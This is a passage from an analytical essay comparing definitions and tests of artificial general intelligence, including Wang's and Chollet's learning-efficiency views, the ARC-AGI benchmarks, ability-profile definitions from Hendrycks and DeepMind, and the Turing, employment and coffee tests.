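Legg and Hutter put no limit on an agent's time, memory or computing power. The highest possible score on their measure belongs to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers all possible futures before every move. For Wang, removing those limits removes the problem that intelligence exists to solve. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

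"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for any sum it accepts. Wang means a system that must take on problems for which it has no reliable procedure, or no time to follow one. He requires the system to be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks.

A night porter at a small hotel works under all three conditions. He can attend to only so much at once, so he has to decide what to ignore. When one guest reports a leak while another is asking for a taxi, he has to respond soon enough for his help to be useful. He can't know in advance everything guests will ask for, and some of what they tell him will contradict what he believed. No procedure guarantees the right decision, but he can draw on what happened on earlier nights.

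For Wang, adapting means trying to use past experience, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the porter orders the taxi early because traffic has been bad all week, he has adapted, even if the road is clear tonight and the taxi comes so soon that the guest has to hurry. The change must also occur within the lifetime of a single system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count.

The opposite of intelligence in this sense is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A program that sorts names alphabetically never makes a mistake, but it has no intelligence. Wang grants that a fixed ability is simpler and more efficient when nothing changes, and that neither it nor intelligence is useful when everything changes unpredictably.

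Legg and Hutter had considered definitions like this one and called resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

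The rat is a better argument against scoring intelligence per gram of brain than against Wang's definition. Under that definition a system must cope with scarce resources, as the rat does, but it doesn't count as more intelligent just because it has fewer of them. Some of the disagreement between Wang and Legg and Hutter is verbal. Wang says that Legg and Hutter aren't wrong and that the two sides are working on different problems. But an engineer has to choose between the two approaches, because a machine designed to manage scarce time needs ways to set priorities and forget things, while AIXI doesn't.

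Wang's definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, so an animal or a weak program could have some intelligence in his sense. Someone judging whether Astra is AGI can use the definition to decide what to look for, but it sets no level that a machine has to reach.

### General algorithms and general systems

Xu, who works in the same department as Wang at Temple University, similarly defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt to an open environment using limited computing resources. In an open environment, nobody has specified the problems beforehand and old regularities may stop holding.

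Xu also describes a distinction between general algorithms and general systems. People can apply a general algorithm to many problems, but they must set up a separate solver for each. A general system handles new problems on its own after its release, without anyone changing its code.

By this distinction, the General Problem Solver (GPS) was a general algorithm, because a person had to set it up for each kind of task. Wang adds that GPS did not work in real time, and that its designers did not design it to learn or revise its rules of thumb. A version that worked out the ranking of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi without human help would have been closer to a general system.

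Xu concludes that typical machine learning systems show intelligence while they are training but not while they are being tested, because by then they have stopped learning. This would seem to rule out most chatbots, since their makers fix the model's internal settings before release. A user can still teach a chatbot the rules of an invented card game and then play the game with it in the same conversation. The settings stay the same, but the model adapts its behaviour to what it has just read. Whether this is learning in Xu's sense depends on whether learning must leave a lasting change in the system.

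### Chollet: skill in proportion to practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things the same way. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers, or to an enormous number of practice games. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill in these ways.

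He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet also averages over the different courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill. He measures the last three quantities against the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

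- *Prior knowledge* is the share of that information the system has before it starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during training that is still new to it.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that remains to be worked out by someone who has both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Storing the points takes more space than storing the rule and gave no advantage in training. Chollet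 concludes that the simplest account of the past may leave out information a learner needs for the future. His view differs from that of Legg and Hutter, who want to reward agents for preferring the simplest account.

His formula distinguishes between two learners who would score the same on a test of skill. Suppose two trainees learn to tune pianos to the same standard, one after practising on ten pianos and the other after a hundred. Both start with half the information they need, which counts as 0.5. Each piano offers 0.05 of relevant information to a trainee who has not yet absorbed it.

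| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Total | Score if value, skill and difficulty each equal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trainee | 0.5 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Second trainee | 0.5 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 5.5 | 0.18 |

The second trainee's experience counts as ten times the first's because she needed to meet the same information repeatedly. If the first trainee had practised on another ninety pianos, they would not have counted against him, since he had nothing left to learn from them. Both will tune the next piano equally well, but Chollet's definition gives a reason to expect the first trainee to do better with a harpsichord. That reason is weak after a single task, because he may just have a good ear for pianos, so Chollet averages over many tasks.

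A machine with the whole solution programmed into it would do badly on this measure. Its prior knowledge would be close to 1, and its generalisation difficulty close to zero, because it would have nothing left to work out. The gigantic table of responses fails for the same reason.

Chollet's formula shares two problems with Legg and Hutter's. It relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. It also needs a weight for each task, based on the value placed on that task. Chollet calls the choice of values subjective, and says that anyone measuring human-like intelligence should value the tasks that matter to humans and ignore the rest. He intends the definition to help researchers build better tests, and does not claim it is the only true one.

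### How the ARC-AGI tests try to measure it

Chollet published such a test along with the definition. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the second grid for a new example, with every cell correct.

In one task, the first grid in each pair contains several small shapes, some of them repeated, and the right answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker is not told to count, and after one pair the rule could just as well be to pick the largest shape or the one nearest a corner. The other pairs rule out these alternatives.

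The design follows the parts of the definition. To control prior knowledge, the tasks use only ideas that psychologists think people have from very early in life, such as object persistence, counting small collections and symmetry. To control experience, each task has only a few examples. To make generalisation necessary, each task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private. But the score is only the share of tasks solved, and Chollet admitted that the test did not quantify how much generalisation each task required.

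*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest test, also covers the history of the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. In 2024 a competitor reached 53.5% by continuing to train a model during the test on the few examples it was given. That December, OpenAI's o3 achieved what Chollet called a breakthrough. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

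ARC Prize takes o3's result to show that reasoning models could adapt, to some extent, to a task they had not seen, whereas earlier models could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training. If that is right, a model can show some intelligence in Chollet's sense after its training ends, contrary to Xu's remark about machine learning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds on an average task, up from 30 on the first test. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

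| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, searching through hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry, training during the test | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, a small model from an Nvidia team | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
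| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) contrasts language models' scores of under 20% on ARC-AGI-2 with over 90% on many parts of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. It concludes that knowledge and fluid reasoning are independent. But the gap, which later models closed, shows only that one test was harder. To show independence, researchers would have to find that models with more knowledge reason no better, and the strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that they reason better.

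By then ARC Prize had its own doubts about the two older tests. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the correct solutions, repeating this until it has trained on millions of puzzles. The private tasks are then no longer very new to the model. ARC Prize found a clue that something like this had happened when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the test's name nor any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code that ARC tasks use. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score. In 2019 Chollet had warned against using tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will, and the grid puzzles turned out to be such tasks.

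### Learning a game without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and may be able to click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the keys do, form an idea of the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of the games are private and deliberately differ from the 25 that anyone can play.

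The score depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A machine that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

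The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, and ten people tried each game. It accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that an average person would finish them all. The baseline for each level is the median performance among people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who gave up.

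When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. Scores this low mean that the models rarely got past the first level or two, not only that they were slow. The squared ratio sharply lowers scores for inefficiency, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level at that pace would still have scored about 4%. The results are strong evidence of a gap in March 2026, although six months later Astra nearly completed the test under one of two set-ups.

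Before the launch, ARC Prize also tested models with a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let a model write code to search its own record of past moves. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, it scored 0% either way. The researchers had access to only three of the public games when they built the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such help doesn't reliably carry over to new games, so it decided to base its official scores on models without a special harness. In Xu's terms, a harness made for particular games turns the model into a general algorithm, with people doing part of the setup.

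Counting actions allows comparison between people and machines, but it leaves out most of what Wang means by resources. Reasoning longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score, even though ARC Prize put the cost of fully testing one leading model at tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation calls its decision to reduce all kinds of efficiency to this one number "opinionated". A system could match people on ARC-AGI-3 by learning from equally few moves while using far more computation, and it would get full credit for that under Chollet's definition.

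It is also uncertain how far success at these games predicts success elsewhere. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet recognized this risk in 2019. He conjectured that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it with Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in broad mental abilities. ARC Prize now points out that scores on its first two tests rose shortly before AI agents became useful to programmers. That is encouraging, but scores on many other benchmarks were rising too. A better check would be whether models that do well on new ARC games also need fewer examples to learn something unrelated, such as an unfamiliar accounting system.

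### Slow learners

Chollet's definition makes a slow learner less intelligent than a fast one even if both end up with the same skills. Ng (2025) disagrees in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, arguing that a highly intelligent system can be inefficient at learning. He separates what a system can do at a given time from its ability to move on to new tasks. He imagines a language model that can no longer change in any way but reliably solves problems of a certain kind, and he would still call it intelligent in that domain.

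*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes much the same distinction in terms of physics. It defines the efficiency of learning as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A system that has stopped learning gains no such structure, so its current efficiency is zero, though it still has some intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

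A retired judge who can no longer form lasting memories may still be able to take apart a legal argument, and it would be absurd to call her unintelligent. This is a problem for the view that intelligence requires lasting learning. It is less of a problem for Chollet, because the judge can still adapt to an argument she has never heard before, at least while she holds it in mind.

Defenders of Chollet's view can appeal to ordinary usage. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people tend to call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. But people also admire a scientist who was slow at school and later made great discoveries, so usage does little to settle the dispute.

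Another reply is that Chollet's main measure of efficiency is based on how much information a learner needs, not how much time. A student who spends a year on one textbook and can then solve problems unlike any in it has learned slowly but, by Chollet's measure, very efficiently. A learner who needs a hundred examples where another needs ten scores badly. This reply answers many of the cases that make the objection attractive, but not Ng's unchanging model.

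The best reply is that some tasks offer little practice. If a task comes with only three examples, a learner that needs a hundred will fail where one that needs three succeeds, so a difference in efficiency becomes a difference in ability. ARC Prize thinks this inefficiency still limited the reasoning models of early 2026. It says they could automate work in fields where they already had enough knowledge and a computer could check their answers exactly, but had trouble elsewhere. The foundation adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field, which is too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about engines. But people do seem to need far fewer examples than these models to get started.

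How much this matters depends on how often machines will face tasks that nobody could have practised. A company can train one model on ten million invoices and then run thousands of copies of it, so a slow learner may be as useful as a fast one. In the first week of an unknown disease, no one has ten million cases to train on. Someone who expects most valuable work to be like processing invoices has good reason to care mainly about present skill, but efficient learning matters more if a larger share of the work is like responding to a new disease. People who disagree about how much work is of each kind would still disagree if they stopped using the word "intelligence".

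## The view that AGI is a profile of human mental abilities

Some researchers treat learning as only one ability among several, because a machine might learn new games as quickly as a person and still forget every conversation as soon as it ended. They list human mental abilities and test a machine on each to see whether it has them all. One group used this approach to score two models in October 2025, and another published a more detailed testing plan in March 2026.

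### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Nearly all the major IQ tests given to individuals now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

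The theory has three layers, with *g*, the general factor, at the top. The second layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory, and the third contains narrow ones, such as memory for lists. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. They reorganise the rest into ten abilities worth ten points each.

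| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
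| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

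GPT-4 scored zero on sight and sound because it could not take in images or audio. The zeros for long-term memory storage have a different cause, which Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Developers freeze a model after training, so it starts every new session without having learned anything from the last one. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought this one would need a breakthrough.

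In long-term memory retrieval, GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual questions taken without internet access, it made up answers to more than 30% of them. Both models earned their three points for speed by reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly.

GPT-5 lost points under several headings because of problems with images and sound. It got full marks for working memory in text but lost six points for working memory in other media, and another ten for visual and auditory processing. These account for at least 16 of the 43 missing points, so its 57% score partly reflects how much better it was with text than with anything else.

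Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, a level well beyond most college graduates. They define AGI by a set of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

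GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That September, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a body linked to the annual AGI conferences, compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests. It found evidence on several suggested components of general intelligence but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. Strong results in mathematics and software do not show how many of GPT-5's lost points Astra would gain, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

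### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew their list of ten faculties from a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs, such as speech or mouse clicks, and executive functions include planning and suppressing unhelpful impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

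The two lists overlap a good deal but divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people learn largely at school. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge of the world as a kind of memory and have no separate faculty for any of these three, but they do have separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across other headings, including two points for working out what other people believe. They give planning one point.

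Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their list of abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it off DeepMind's list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to measure it for every faculty. They also include control of a body or robot under "generation", while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills.

Burnell and colleagues would work out what percentage of a large sample of adults a machine beats on each faculty. This would give a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, instead of a total number of points. Their paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems. Google also started a public contest, with prizes totalling $200,000, to create tests for the five faculties where existing tests were weakest.

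Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that under this framework a model would have to match the human median on all ten faculties to be AGI. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They write that a system that falls behind people on any faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, but they say only that a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

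Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5. Each score can then be treated as the sum of a part shared by all ten faculties and a part specific to one, with all eleven parts varying independently and by the same amount. A person is above the median on every faculty only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all ten specific parts. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so about one person in eleven would pass. If the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would. A machine that passed would therefore be more consistently capable than most of the people in the sample.

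### Combining uneven scores

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on a tenth, long-term memory storage. Its average is 90%, but its overall score is 0% if the weakest ability sets the score. A second system that scores 90% on all ten abilities gets 90% under either rule. Judged by their averages, the two systems are equally close to AGI, although only the second could remember what a colleague told it last week.

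Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the same case and say that the first system would have a form of amnesia, despite its high total. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and accept that other weights would also be reasonable. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead proposes replacing the plain average. He argues that mental abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. He uses a family of averages:

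*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the ten scores, and *p* determines how far high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure is the average value of *M*<sub>*p*</sub> as *p* goes from −1 to 1.

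| Rule | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | All ten at 90% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 25% | 90% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 38% | 90% | 7% | 24% |

The 58% figure for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the definition. Multiplying by zero gives zero, but the first column shows 25% and 38% because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, the geometric mean would be 63% and his own measure 56%. No test can tell an ability at a millionth of the human level from a missing one, so his measure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice in the cases it was designed for.

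Fourati defends his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and that these scores are closer to his 24% than to 58%. But there is no reason why the percentage of puzzles a model solves should equal its percentage of human ability. A model could solve every puzzle and still be unable to remember anything the next day.

The weights can affect a score as much as the formula does. In the list of 16 broad abilities, storing and retrieving long-term memories is one ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If they had kept it as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored higher, at 61%, with no change in what it could do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory to measure generality but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. By that measure, a system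 with perfect scores for thinking and zero for sensing and movement would be 50% general.

None of these choices affects whether a system meets the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, and an average of 100% requires 100% on every ability. The choices do affect claims about how far AI is from AGI. Khoja and Hiscott's article describes AI as already halfway there, which is true of the plain average but not of the lowest score.

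A threshold slightly below 100% also excludes the worst gaps. A model scoring above 95% has lost fewer than five points, so it must have more than half marks for every ability, though its memory could still be poor. In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release such a model by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note added when his article with Hiscott appeared elsewhere, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

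In public argument, people can easily overlook the requirement that AGI match humans on every ability. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Like the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, this claim compares AI with well-educated adults, but it does not require the same breadth of ability. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the definition did not support the claim.

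### Whether a human list suits machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who is excellent at mathematics will very probably be able to remember yesterday's lunch. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so a guess about its memory based on its mathematics score would have been badly wrong.

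Benchmark scores correlate across language models, but the benchmarks cover only some of the abilities on the list. They don't measure, for example, whether a model remembers a conversation from last week. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 12 benchmarks. They interpreted it as general *achievement*, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of reasoning about new problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also tracks four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding over time. The main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models appeared. The second figure is based on only four models, so the drop is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

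If a machine is more likely than a person to have one ability without another, testers have more reason to check each ability separately. They also have less reason to trust a list that psychologists derived from correlations between people's scores. Like *g*, such a list reflects only differences between people. If all adults were equally good at telling a memory from a dream, that ability would not show up in the correlations, however much people relied on it. A machine could lack it and still get full marks on tests based on the list. DeepMind's list is less prone to this problem because it draws on studies of patients, which can reveal a nearly universal ability when a few people lose it.

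A test designed for people may also measure something else in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on an IQ test made of abstract pictures when they received the problems as text. Models did much worse on ARC puzzles when the grids were enlarged but the logic stayed the same, a change a person would barely notice. A low score on such a test suggests weak reasoning in a person, but much of these models' trouble seems to have been in seeing the puzzle.

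A list of human abilities may also set the wrong requirements. A blind lawyer would lose all ten points for visual processing on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and probably more for speed and working memory, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently and that some features of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines. They also mention abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly, and expect later versions of their list to include these.

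*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* goes further and proposes describing each intelligence, animal or artificial, by the range of things it is good at, without treating the human range as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they set out to define human-level AI, not every possible kind of intelligence. That answers the objection to their definition, but it limits what we can conclude from a low score. A machine that matched people on the whole list would have a very strong claim to be general, but one that fell short might be narrow or might be general in a way the list does not cover.

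### Notes, search and missing memories

The two groups come closest to a real disagreement over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds that use one of a system's strengths to hide a weakness. For example, a model can search the internet instead of recalling a fact, or reread a long record of earlier work instead of remembering it. They say these workarounds can give a false impression of generality, and that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

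Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, and they ask what a system can do rather than how it does it. But they see a problem when a tool supplies the ability that a test is meant to measure. If a system looks up a historical event online, a test meant to measure its memory for history instead measures how well it searches. They would decide which tools to allow for each test, and give the human participants the same ones.

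Suppose an office assistant built on a language model writes notes at the end of each day, reads them the next morning, and then correctly answers a question about what a client wanted the day before. Burnell and colleagues could count this as memory if the notes are part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it a contortion, but they allow that real long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings. Because they don't require memory to be in the original model, their objection to the notes must be that notes work less well.

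An employer could check that without deciding what counts as memory or as AGI. After three months the notes may be too long to read each morning, and a good assistant learns some things that are hard to write down, such as which of a client's complaints are serious. If the assistant with notes improved as much over those months as a new employee does, the missing ability would matter little for that job. If it kept making the mistakes of its first week, the zero for long-term memory storage would have predicted its work better than its correct answer about yesterday did.

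## The view that AGI means passing tests and doing human work

Many people would define AGI by the tests a machine passes or the share of human work it can do. An employer can likewise judge the office assistant by three months of its work, without a theory of memory.

This view is attractive partly because anyone can check a result. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can watch a robot try to make coffee and agree on whether it succeeded, without knowing how it works inside. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so Morris and colleagues rejected Searle's strong AI as a standard and recommended defining AGI by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. Many people also care about results. A machine that did a bookkeeper's job would threaten her income just as much whether or not it understood the work.

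### The imitation game

In Turing's game, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and both try to pass for human. Cohen (2005) wrote in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that everyone likes how the game stands in for many other abilities. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that nothing could win without being able to perform "indefinitely many other intelligent actions". An interrogator can ask about anything, so a machine with only a few tricks should soon fail.

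In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should choose the machine about half the time.

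Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to do this while playing a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
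|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Over 1,023 three-player games, interrogators judged GPT-4.5, when given a persona, to be the human far more often than they chose the real person. They usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they weren't simply guessing. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had passed the three-player game, and that no system had robustly done so before.

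The same study gives reasons to doubt Dennett's claim. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Prompting GPT-4.5 to play a laconic teenager doubled its success rate without adding to its knowledge. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the game as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They deny that simple tricks explain the whole result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same conversation.

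A defender of the game could ask for longer conversations and better interrogators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a harder version from the Loebner Prize competition, in which a program would have to fool half the judges for 30 minutes and also interpret sound and pictures. Passing it would probably be better evidence of general ability, but it is a stricter test than Turing's, for which he suggested five minutes.

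### Jobs and coffee

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's game with an "employment test". Programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. His sample list, reprinted by the Foresight Institute, includes computer programmers, paralegals and marriage counsellors, as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

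This is close to Simon's forecast of 1965, but Nilsson argued for one general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). Passing the employment test would not prove that a machine was such a system. Adams and colleagues warn that a developer could meet any long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a program that recognises which task it has received and passes it to a specialised program. To rule that out, judges would have to look inside the machine or keep giving it jobs that its makers had not expected.

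Nilsson first required programs to do the jobs, but later in the paper he said that the ability to automate them would be enough, partly because many current jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, but conceded that this would be a little unfair because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams.

The best-known test of a single job comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who in 2007 doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues developed this into a full test. The robot must knock at the door and explain itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the machine, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.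 Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

They also thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat on, because kitchens vary so much that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that can learn any household chore. A company could now collect recordings from many thousands of kitchens and train a robot that makes excellent coffee but can't fold a shirt, though their guess was reasonable in 2012. A machine without a body would fail the test even if it could do every desk job. Morris and colleagues avoid that result by saying that physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for it.

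### What OpenAI's charter leaves open

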